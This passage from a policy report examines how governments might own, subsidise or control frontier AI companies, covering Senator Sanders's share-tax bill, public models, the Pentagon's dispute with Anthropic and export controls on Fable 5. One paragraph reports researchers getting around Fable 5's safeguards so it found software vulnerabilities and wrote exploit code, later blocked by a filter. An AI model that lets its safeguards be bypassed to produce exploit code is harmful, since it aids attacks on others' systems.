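| All of Class A | 49.9% |
| 50% of Class A and half of Class F's votes | 50% |

Even a government that bought every ordinary share would be outvoted whenever the founders agreed with one another. If they disagreed, the votes of their Class F share would split the same way as the Class A votes, which would give a large Class A holder far more influence. The Class F share also disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days. A public stake in Class A could therefore have almost no power for years and then become the largest block of votes.

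Senator Sanders's bill would avoid the first of these problems, because the Treasury would receive half of each class of shares. Anthropic has one Class F share, so it would have to issue a second one to the Treasury. But two shares cannot each carry 50.1% of the votes. If they split that figure, the Treasury would have 25.05% from Class F and 24.95% from Class A, or exactly 50%. It could then block any measure that needed a majority of all votes, but it would need another shareholder's support to pass one. Similarly, if the Treasury and the trust each held a Class T share with equal rights, neither could use it to elect directors without the other's consent, and the company might be unable to fill most of its board.

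A drafter could fix this by stating what happens to a class that consists of a single share. It would be harder to stop founders from moving their control out of shares before the tax fell due, for instance into a contract that required the company to seek their approval. The bill defines equity in a corporation as stock, so the definition would not cover such a contract.

A government that mainly wants to block certain decisions may do better with a golden share like the one the US government holds in US Steel, which carries vetoes set out in writing in advance. At Anthropic, 5% of the equity and a veto over specified decisions would give the state more control over those decisions than half of the Class A shares would.

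### Does the public have a claim?

Senator Sanders mainly argues that AI companies built their products from other people's work. Their models learned from books, songs, journalism, computer code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. The summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* quotes Altman acknowledging that the models learned from humanity's "collective experience, knowledge, [and] learnings". Sanders concludes that the public should own part of the result, as Alaskans share in their state's oil money.

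Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that Alaska and Norway built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled. The novels and newspaper articles in the training data belong to their authors, not the US government, and licence fees would compensate those authors more directly. Many of them live abroad and would receive nothing from an American fund. The training-data argument is also weaker for some of the companies, such as chipmakers, which depend far less on these works than OpenAI does.

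A supporter could reply that each author's contribution can't realistically be traced, and that paying everyone is a rough but workable substitute. That is a reasonable argument for giving the public some claim on the profits of AI models. But it doesn't explain why the public's stake should be 50%, or why the state should take shares instead of levying an ordinary tax.

The better argument for shares is that they capture gains a profits tax would miss. A company that spends everything it earns on new data centres may report no profit for years and owe little tax, even as its shares become very valuable. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, adds that the government would lose nothing if the companies' value fell. That is true in the sense that it would have paid nothing for the shares. Lichtenberg calls a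 stake in companies that lose billions "a bailout in a blazer", but this criticism is stronger against plans in which the government pays. The bill also forbids using the fund to rescue an AI company, though once households expected money from the fund, a future Congress might find it hard to let a large company fail.

Sanders also wants the public to have control. He told reporters that the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no", and that its representatives could work to stop decisions that would cause widespread job losses. Congress could achieve much of this by regulation, which would also bind companies in which the state held no shares. But a director hears about a product earlier than a regulator does, while engineers are still designing it, and can object before the company has spent the money. His influence depends on how many votes support him, and in a company like Anthropic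 there could be few.

### The effect on investment

Opponents expect public ownership to reduce investment and slow innovation. Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that competition reveals which ideas work, and that officials would replace it with political choices about which companies and products to support. The American Action Forum expects suppliers to worry less about having the best product and more about having the best relationship with the White House.

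These are predictions about how officials would behave, and a passive owner might do none of these things. A more definite problem with Sanders's bill comes from its rule that the Treasury receives a free share for every new share issued.

Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after paying the tax, so the Treasury and the private shareholders each hold shares worth $50 billion. The company sells new shares for $10 billion to build a data centre that is worth what it cost. The company is now worth $110 billion. The Treasury still owns half, or $55 billion, although it contributed nothing. The new investors want shares worth the $10 billion they paid. That leaves $45 billion for the old private shareholders, who have lost $5 billion by making a sound investment. They would break even only if the data centre were worth $20 billion, twice its cost.

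Borrowing or reinvesting profits would not have this effect, because the Treasury would bear half the cost. Companies would therefore borrow more and sell fewer shares, which would make them more fragile. Young companies would suffer most, since they have little profit to reinvest and banks are reluctant to lend to them. The same rule would make it expensive to pay researchers in shares. Congress could remove most of the problem by exempting shares that a company sells for cash at the market price, but then the public's stake would gradually fall below half.

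Some supporters might not mind less investment. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and people who fear a race between the companies may agree with him. But it would be difficult to have both a slower industry and a $7 trillion fund. The estimate uses current share prices, which implies that the companies are worth about $14 trillion together. Investors pay those prices because they expect rapid growth and plan to keep the profits. If the tax reduced the companies' combined value by 30%, the fund would start with $4.9 trillion.

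### Political control of the models

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, warns that a "central government AI" could rewrite history, monitor citizens and make access to services depend on approved behaviour. People increasingly get their information from AI, so an administration that controlled a model could also influence what they read about politics. Sacks expects conservatives to be the victims, but his argument applies equally to anyone who distrusts whoever is president.

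His objection is most serious for full nationalisation. Schneier and Sanders reply that public models would be open to inspection and democratic oversight, whereas private companies are accountable to shareholders. Open models would make some manipulation easier to detect. Congressional oversight is less reliable because the president's party often controls Congress too. A government that took over a laboratory would need rules to stop officials from dictating the model's answers, like those that protect journalists at some public broadcasters.

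The objection is much weaker against a 5% stake without votes. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* treats all public stakes alike, arguing that participation in profits "inevitably becomes government participation in direction." That claim is too strong. The state already takes part of every profitable company's earnings through corporate tax without directing them all, and its Intel shares came with no board seat. It is fair to worry that a small stake could grow or give officials an excuse to interfere. But a president who wants to pressure an AI company can already threaten its contracts or permits, and non-voting shares would add little to that power.

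### A regulator that owns what it regulates

DeHaven makes a more practical objection. The government buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them, and he doubts that it could do all this fairly as a shareholder. If delaying a dangerous model would reduce a company's value by $10 billion, a public fund that owned half the company would lose $5 billion. A safety regulator might still order the delay, but the treasury and everyone who expected money from the fund would have a reason to oppose it.

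Corporate tax already gives the government some interest in high profits, so public ownership would partly enlarge an existing conflict of interest. But the tax applies to all companies, while a fund owns shares in only some. A government that owned half of OpenAI would gain from rules that kept small competitors out of the market, or from a ban on open-weight models. The American Action Forum expects the companies to use the government's place on their boards to lobby for such rules.

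Separating the owner from the regulator would reduce the conflict of interest. The fund could have its own managers, and the safety agency could have a protected budget and no duty to consider share prices. But both would still belong to the same government, and Congress would write their rules. A small, non-voting stake would reduce the conflict further, but it would not give the government the control that Sanders wants. Thierer would avoid the conflict altogether by relying on broad taxes and general regulation, which can raise money and restrain companies without making the state a shareholder.

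Another difficulty with Sanders's bill is that the same owner would have directors in competing companies. The American Action Forum points out that the Clayton Act, an American competition law, restricts one person from serving on the boards of two competitors. Index funds already own shares in rival companies, but they do not usually appoint directors with instructions to pursue common goals. The bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate competitors' behaviour, but this seems hard to enforce when every public director has the same goals.

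If the courts did enforce it strictly, the ban could defeat one of the bill's main purposes. Suppose the public directors persuaded OpenAI not to sell an agent that replaces call centre staff. Employers would buy a similar agent from Anthropic or Google, so the restriction would protect jobs only if all the companies adopted it. Yet competition law exists to prevent companies from coordinating in this way. Congress would have to write an exception or impose the restriction on the whole industry.

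## Subsidising companies or building public models

A government can pay for AI without owning an AI company. Public money reaches frontier development in five main ways.

| Form | What the public receives | Where the state can attach terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Grants and tax relief** | Investment that might not otherwise have happened, and sometimes research results | The award or the tax law |
| **Loans and guarantees** | Interest or a fee, and sometimes a right to buy shares | The loan agreement, until the company repays |
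| **Cheap land, power or computing** | Rent, or computing time for researchers | The lease or the rules of access |
| **Purchase contracts** | The service it buys | The contract, mainly for the government's own use |
| **State-built models** | The model itself | The model's licence |

Tax relief usually gives a government the least control of these forms of support, because the law grants it to every company that qualifies and no official negotiates terms. A purchase contract gives more control, since a ministry can refuse to sign. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A customer of that size can demand safeguards for its own work, but it has little control over how other customers, such as banks, use the same model.

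### Tax relief for American data centres

The most expensive American support for AI probably comes from state tax laws, some of them more than a decade old. Most states exempt data centres from sales tax on servers, cooling systems and other equipment. Owners benefit repeatedly, because AI wears out computing equipment in as little as three years. *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* (Hong, 2026) cites an estimate that a $5 billion data centre could easily spend over $1 billion a year on machinery. At a sales tax of 6%, the exemption would save its owner $60 million a year.

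Legislators did not foresee how much the Texas exemption would cost. It cost the state between $5 million and $30 million a year until 2022, according to *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026), and now costs at least $1.3 billion a year. AutoInformed reprints figures for other states from Good Jobs First, which monitors subsidies. Georgia expects to lose $2.5 billion in the 2026 fiscal year, Virginia lost nearly $2 billion in 2025, and Ohio's losses almost tripled in a year to $1.6 billion. Together, the four states forgo about $7.4 billion a year, although the figures do not all cover the same year and not every data centre runs AI.

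Voters often cannot find out who benefits from their state's exemptions. Fortune (2026) reports that 14 states do not publish what the exemptions cost, and only 11 disclose which companies receive them. Indiana recently disclosed its losses, and more than 83% of its subsidy in 2025 went to Amazon.

The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) argues that sales tax exemptions for data centre equipment are not subsidies, because states almost always exempt business equipment and data centres merely get the same treatment. This is a fair point where a small firm buying a server pays no tax either. It is less convincing where a state requires a minimum investment, such as $250 million in Illinois or $200 million in Texas, because a state that reserves an exemption for very large projects is trying to attract them.

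The states may not get much in return. Hong describes a Georgia Tech study in which local employment rose by about 3.5% and household income by 2% after a data centre opened, but electricity prices rose by about 5%. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, found no effect on wages and suggested that subsidies may matter most for the facilities that create the fewest jobs.

About two dozen of the 38 states with data centre incentives considered rolling them back in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Tax Incentives for Data Centers in Flux as Concerns Merge* (2026). Ohio has paused its programme for new applicants. As a compromise, Virginia will tax the electricity that data centres use but still exempt their equipment, according to Taylor's *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (2026).

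### The Genesis Mission

The main federal programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to use AI in science rather than to train a rival to ChatGPT. His executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), compares it to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy is building a platform to give researchers access to government data, supercomputers and AI models, including new models for particular sciences.

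The order named no sum. In July 2026 the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) listed commitments from more than 15 agencies. It is unclear how much of this money is new. IFP, an American think tank, found that most of the Energy Department's early funding for the mission came from its regular budget. The administration also requested $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office that would support Genesis, but the House of Representatives signalled that it would not provide the money. According to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), Darío Gil, who leads the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it.

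Universities and national laboratories lead most of the projects. In October the Department of Energy added 12 awards worth $159 million, which brought the first year's total to 297 projects (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). One of the 12 went to a team led by a private company, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, for a simulation of its fusion device.

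AI companies mostly take part as partners and contribute their own resources. The American Institute of Physics reports that members of the mission's consortium promised over $800 million, some of it in kind. Google's $40 million consists of cloud credits and tokens, the units companies use to measure model usage. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have signed agreements with the department. In return for their contributions, consortium members get access to the department's data, expertise and facilities.

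Whether this is a good bargain for the public depends on who owns the results. The executive order did not decide this, but required the energy secretary to write policies on the ownership, licensing and commercialisation of whatever the mission produces. Without a policy favourable to the public, a company could use a national laboratory's data to improve a model and then charge the laboratory full price to use it.

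### South Korea's contest for a national model

South Korea pays companies to build models that the country can control. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, and planned to eliminate the weakest at regular evaluations. The Korea Times (2025) put the initial budget at about 200 billion won ($136 million) for chips, data and staff. Much of the money goes to chips. Renting 1,000 chips for one team for six months cost 31 billion won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Budget Invested in GPUs, Data, and Labor Costs*. According to an OECD database, the state is also buying 13,000 chips for about 1.46 trillion won to expand national computing capacity.

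In return for its support, the public gets a model that others may use. The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025) reports that the teams proposed open-source policies that allow commercial use. The ministry also requires the teams to train their models from scratch and keep them free of outside licensing restrictions, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). A foreign company therefore cannot withdraw permission to use a part that the model depends on.

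The project aimed for at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. Money Today (2026) reported that by August 2026 the ministry was weighing a major restructuring because it considered the remaining gap so large. The ministry has since decided to continue, with three teams left and two finalists due in February 2027. But Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that it also plans a separate frontier programme from March with 4.7 trillion won. That is more than 23 times the first project's initial budget.

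The state could run the new programme through a special purpose company, a firm created for a single project, and hold shares in it. At the end of September the ministry had not decided whether to create one, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026).

### European computing and a Swiss public model

The European Union has concentrated on computing power. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. It planned them as public-private partnerships that would serve companies as well as researchers. Britain has promised up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit that can invest in British AI companies, so the public may own shares in them.

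Switzerland built a model itself. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. They published the model's parameters, its training code and an account of its training data, under a licence that allows commercial use. Apertus is unusually good evidence of what a small country can do, and of how far that is from the frontier. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, which in training are fragments of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token:

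6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

That is below the 10<sup>25</sup> operations at which a model would count towards the tax in Senator Sanders's bill.

### Guarantees and the fear of a bailout

A loan guarantee can expose taxpayers to large losses, although the government pays nothing unless the borrower fails. Suppose lenders would charge an AI company 9% on a $10 billion loan, but only 5% if the government guaranteed it. The company saves $400 million a year in interest, and its shareholders keep the profits if it succeeds. If it fails and its data centres are worth only half the debt, taxpayers owe the lenders the remaining $5 billion.

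The state can ask for something in return for guaranteeing a loan. When Congress guaranteed loans to the carmaker Chrysler after 1979, the Treasury received warrants (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) and later sold them for $311 million. The state could also charge a fee. But if the fee were as large as the interest saved, the company would have little reason to want the guarantee unless nobody would lend to it otherwise, and companies in that position are the riskiest to guarantee.

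OpenAI started the American debate in November 2025, when its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could help finance AI chips. She soon withdrew the suggestion, and Altman wrote that the company neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that the US had at least five major frontier companies and that others would take the place of one that failed.

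Sacks's argument works if one company fails because its competitors are better, but it works less well in a general crash, when those competitors are also short of money. The companies' suppliers would be in trouble too. Cloud providers expect to receive roughly $800 billion from Anthropic's computing commitments, and some of them have borrowed to build the data centres. A government might let Anthropic's shareholders lose everything and still feel compelled to rescue the banks. Politicians can promise not to rescue them, but lenders know the promise is difficult to keep once a crisis has started.

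Government loans can also support AI indirectly. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion to Constellation, an electricity company, to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft had already agreed to buy the power. The loan therefore helps Microsoft's data centres, but the department's contract is with Constellation, so it is poorly suited to setting conditions on AI.

### The case for a public option

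Vincent, Bau and colleagues use "public AI" to mean models that public bodies fund, provide and govern, and that anyone can use. Their paper *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023) compares one version to a public option in banking, where the state offers a basic service alongside private firms.

The argument about access has persuaded most governments. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government can decide who gets the leading American models. A country with its own model would keep at least a basic service if it lost access to those models. The model would serve as insurance, so it does not have to be the best in the world, but it must run on chips the country already has.

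Transparency is a stronger argument for a fully public model than for a subsidised private one. Outside researchers can rarely examine the internals of commercial models, and companies publish little about their design. Researchers could study how a public model works and what it produces in ordinary use. Vincent and colleagues add that officials who have built a model will be better at regulating models built by others. This would be a benefit even if few citizens used the public model.

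A public model could also limit what private companies charge. Suppose it processes a batch of insurance claims for $2, but makes mistakes that cost $5 to correct. A private model that makes no mistakes can then charge up to $7 before customers switch. A better public model would lower this ceiling, but it would not limit what companies charge for their most capable agents to do work that the public model cannot do. Free open-weight models already put similar pressure on prices, so the extra saving from a public one may be small. The saving would be larger in languages and public services that commercial developers neglect.

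### The case against

The usual objection to public models is that they are too small to reach the frontier. Genesis's $5 billion is about 0.6% of Anthropic's computing commitments, South Korea's planned 4.7 trillion won (about $3.2 billion) is 0.4%, and the EU's €20 billion is around 3%. The comparisons are rough because Anthropic will spend its money over several years and the governments have their own timetables. But even a government that spent ten times as much would be behind Anthropic, which also has competitors. IFP advises the Energy Department to consider coordinating and reducing risk for others instead of trying to lead in computing.

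Vincent and colleagues accept that public AI must be competitive or "risk irrelevance". How competitive it must be depends on its purpose. An emergency reserve or a research tool can lag by a year, but a model meant to win customers from OpenAI has to keep up. South Korea committed itself to this harder task when it set its 95% target.

Subsidies also tend to favour companies that are already large. Minimum investments of hundreds of millions of dollars exclude small data centre operators. In South Korea, two of the three remaining teams belong to big business groups. Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that the ministry eliminated Motif Technologies, a startup, despite its strong results on international benchmarks. The ministry may have had good reasons, but officials who choose national champions will sometimes choose the wrong ones. Much of the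 money also goes to Nvidia for chips, whichever team wins.

Taxpayers bear the losses in either case. If a public model attracts no users, the state is left with a model that will soon be obsolete, and if a subsidised company fails, the state may not even have a model. This risk is a reason to demand open publication or shares in exchange for large grants. It is a weaker reason to avoid public models, because a small one can be cheap. South Korea's first project started with about a tenth of what Texas gives up in a year.

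### Jobs at the data centre, but not elsewhere

None of the main American documents on Genesis addresses the replacement of workers. The executive order includes promises to "enhance workforce productivity" and automate research workflows, and it provides for fellowships and training. In its July announcement, the White House aims to double the country's research output, partly with laboratories that run experiments autonomously. Neither document covers the effect on technicians and junior researchers. In *Statement on the Launch of the Bio Genesis Mission*, Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, writes that AI "will not replace" scientific judgment, but his concern is the quality of the science rather than jobs.

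The omission matters because Genesis could replace labour directly. If AI doubles what a laboratory can do, the government can get twice as much research or the same amount with fewer people, and the order has no rule for choosing. IFP notes that the Energy Department also wants to use AI to speed up permitting and other bureaucratic work that civil servants now do.

State tax relief, by contrast, often has employment conditions. Virginia requires each data centre to create at least 50 new jobs that pay more than 150% of the average local wage. Georgia's exemption emphasises "high quality" jobs, according to the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Data Center Tax Exemption Summary Revised* (2025). The AI Now Institute's *Tax, Subsidies, and Incentives* proposes stricter standards for pay and local hiring. All of these terms concern the people who build and run the site. A company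 could employ 50 well-paid technicians in Virginia, run agents there that replace 5,000 clerks in other states, and keep its exemption. Still, the conditions show that legislators are willing to make AI subsidies depend on jobs, and a wider condition would extend existing practice.

South Korea's published tests for its teams cover performance, originality and freedom from foreign control, but not employment. Its open licences would let an employer use a winning model to replace staff, as the Apertus licence does. A later government could not easily withdraw that permission once firms had copied the model.

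Publishing a model's parameters gives the public the most access and transparency, but the state can then no longer enforce labour terms on employers who use the model. A state that wanted to keep that power could run the model on its own servers, where it can cut off users, and publish the training data and test results instead of the parameters. Whoever allocates computing time at gigafactories can also set conditions for using it.

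## Legal powers and the cost of taking control

The US government has no general power to nationalise a company. It has several narrower powers, from accepting a gift of shares to seizing a company and paying for it. Some need only the president's signature, while others need Congress to pass a law or provide money.

| Route, from mildest to strongest | Who must agree | Most likely challenge in court |
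|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary transfer** | The company's directors, and Congress if a new fund is to hold the shares | The gift was made under threat |
| **Purchase of shares** | The seller, and Congress for the money | The department had no authority to buy shares |
| **Contract pressure** | The department that buys | Retaliation, or a breach of procurement law |
| **Defense Production Act order** | The president | The order goes beyond the act |
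| **Tax paid in shares** | Congress | It is an unlawful direct tax, or a taking of property |
| **Purchase in bankruptcy** | The bankruptcy judge, and Congress for the money | Creditors object to the price or terms |
| **Seizure with compensation** | Congress | No law authorises it, or the payment is too low |

### Gifts and purchases of shares

A voluntary transfer, such as the 5% that Altman suggested, needs the consent of the company's directors. Shareholders could sue directors who gave away tens of billions of dollars in stock. Directors of OpenAI and Anthropic would have some protection because both are public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh the public interest against profit. The government cannot compel a company that declines. Microsoft and Meta have reportedly shown little interest (Harvey, 2026, *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*).

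A company may also agree because it fears what officials will do if it refuses. The case of the insurer AIG suggests that such a company would have trouble getting its shares back. In 2008 the Federal Reserve demanded 79.9% of AIG in return for an emergency loan. A trial judge found in 2015 that the Fed had no power to demand the shares, but awarded no damages to the shareholder who sued, because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court dismissed the claim in 2017, ruling that it belonged to AIG, whose board had chosen not to sue.

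The government's Intel stake is the obvious model for a purchase. In August 2025 the government paid $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the company and promised to vote with the board on most matters. The money came from grants already awarded to Intel but not yet paid, so Congress did not have to vote again. It is doubtful whether the law behind most of those grants allows officials to buy shares with them. But a court can consider that question only if someone harmed by the deal sues, and Intel had agreed to it.

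There is no similar pool of unpaid grants for frontier AI companies. If OpenAI is worth $1.4 trillion and Anthropic $2 trillion, a 9.9% stake in each would cost about $337 billion in total, or 38 times the price of the Intel stake. Congress would have to provide nearly all of that money.

The companies could also lose foreign customers if the government took a stake. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who predicts that nobody abroad will trust an AI company partly owned by the US government, just as Americans distrust the Chinese company Huawei. His prediction is probably too strong, since many foreign customers already use American models despite the companies' defence contracts. But a European ministry choosing between similar models would have one more reason to prefer a European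 one.

### Contract pressure and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government department needs no new law to choose its suppliers, so contracts are the easiest way to put pressure on an AI company. The department can set terms for its own use and refuse to buy without them, but it cannot make the company sign. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms, and the courts are still deciding how much of this was legal.

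American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's terms banned using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon demanded in autumn 2025 that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two.

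On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military work.

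Hegseth made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it under each law in a separate court. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She found the designation hard to reconcile with the threat to use the Defense Production Act, because that threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

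A month later a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

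On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

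The best argument for the Pentagon is that elected governments should decide how to fight wars. In the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the lawyer Joel Thayer writes that a company cannot expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". That justifies buying from another company, which Judge Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but not stopping a contractor from using Claude in its civilian business. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars, so even a legally doubtful penalty can heavily pressure a company while it waits for a judgment.

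The case also shows why any contract clause against replacing workers may be hard to enforce. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two contractual restrictions and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. A company that sold Claude to a bank on the same basis would have no way of knowing whether the bank was using it to replace clerks.

### Defense Production Act orders

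The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept orders needed for national defence and to fill them before other work. The government pays for what it orders. Officials can also use the act to demand information. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how President Biden used it in 2023 to require developers to report safety tests and large computing clusters. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, so anyone who plans to rely on it should check which powers are in force.

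The act does not allow the president to take over a company. It originally included a power to requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953. It is less clear whether Hegseth could have used the act to obtain Claude without Anthropic's restrictions. The government could argue that Claude is an existing product and that a supplier's terms should not prevent the military from using it. Anthropic could reply that the regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. A version of Claude retrained to do tasks it now refuses would arguably be a new product. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so the courts did not have to decide the question.

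A president might use the act to claim computing power for defence, which would leave less for employers. But a president could hardly use it to directly limit the replacement of workers, because a court would probably not accept that protecting office jobs is part of national defence.

### Early access and the Fable 5 restriction

Officials can also control when a company releases a model and who may use it. Buntz reports that Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 invites, but does not require, developers to let officials examine their most capable models up to 30 days before launch. Trump had planned to sign a version in May that set a 90-day review, but he cancelled the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks objected that it would slow American companies down.

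Ten days after the order, the government used a compulsory power instead. On June 9, Anthropic had released two versions of a new model: Claude Fable 5 for the public, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for selected cybersecurity partners. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both to foreign nationals everywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone to ensure that it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

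Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives two accounts of what followed. Sacks said the technique could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic considered the vulnerabilities minor and later reported that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same code. If so, the restriction did little to keep dangerous abilities from foreigners, since they could still use the other models.

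Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a certain export. These letters take effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security notes that officials had used them fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment sold to China.

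It is doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. When a customer in Paris asks Claude a question, the model stays on its server and only the answer is sent to the customer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and has said potential access to a technology is not the same as releasing it. Commerce could reply that a rival can collect huge numbers of answers and train its own model on them, a method called distillation. Rozenshtein considers the order's legal framework at least plausible. But he notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

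The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23, but the government lifted the restriction a week later. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, among other conditions. Anthropic also promised to give officials expanded early access to its most capable models and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. The June 2 order had made early access voluntary, but after losing its best models for nearly three weeks, Anthropic had a strong reason to offer it.

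The government paid nothing for this control, which is the main attraction of control without ownership. But a business that builds its software around an American model now has to consider that officials might switch the model off overnight. The Cairo Review predicts that this risk will make Chinese open-weight models more attractive abroad, because Washington cannot withdraw them.

Anthropic and OpenAI both want Congress to set a proper procedure but disagree on how much power it should give the government. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that a government centre evaluate the most capable models before release. The centre could recommend changes to a model but not block it, and the developer could release the model if the centre missed its deadline. Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests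 (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026).

Neither the order nor the restriction concerned jobs. Khan also points out that OpenAI's definition of safety covers catastrophic risks but leaves out the displacement of workers. If Congress adopted that definition, an evaluator would have no reason to ask whether a new model could replace most call centre staff. Export controls are no better suited to preventing job losses, since they exist to keep technology from foreigners. American employers lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not separate them from its other customers.

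### A tax paid in shares

Senator Sanders's bill would take half of each company's shares through a tax. Only Congress can impose a tax, so a president who wanted to do this would have to persuade both houses. Unlike a gift or a purchase, a tax could force an unwilling company to hand over its shares, but it would face serious constitutional objections.

The US Constitution requires Congress to divide any direct tax among the states by population. The Sixteenth Amendment exempts income taxes, but a company that hands over half of its equity is not paying a tax on income. If the courts ruled that this transfer was a direct tax, it would be unconstitutional in its present form. Dividing it by population would require Mississippi's residents, who make up just under 1% of the country's population, to supply just under 1% of the shares, although the state has no frontier AI company.

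Supporters would call the tax an excise, a tax on an activity, which only has to be uniform across the country. The bill's wording supports this argument, since it taxes "systemically important AI activity". In *Flint v. Stone Tracy* (1911), the Supreme Court upheld a tax on doing business as a corporation, even though Congress measured it by the company's income. Opponents would answer that a tax of half the equity falls on ownership, whatever the bill calls it. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the court upheld a tax on the undistributed profits of foreign companies but deliberately left open whether Congress could tax wealth.

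Shareholders could also argue that the bill takes their property without the "just compensation" that the Fifth Amendment requires. Courts rarely treat a tax as a taking. But a tax collected in shares resembles the programme in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which required raisin growers to give the government part of their crop, 47% in one year. The Supreme Court held that the government could not demand the raisins without paying for them.

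The comparison is imperfect because the growers gave up physical goods under a farm programme, while the companies would issue new shares under a tax law. Congress could weaken the objection by letting companies pay an equivalent sum of money instead. Few could raise the money, but the option would make the law look more like an ordinary tax. The government would have to pay full market value for the shares if the law were ruled a taking, but nothing if it were a valid tax.

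### Buying a company out of bankruptcy

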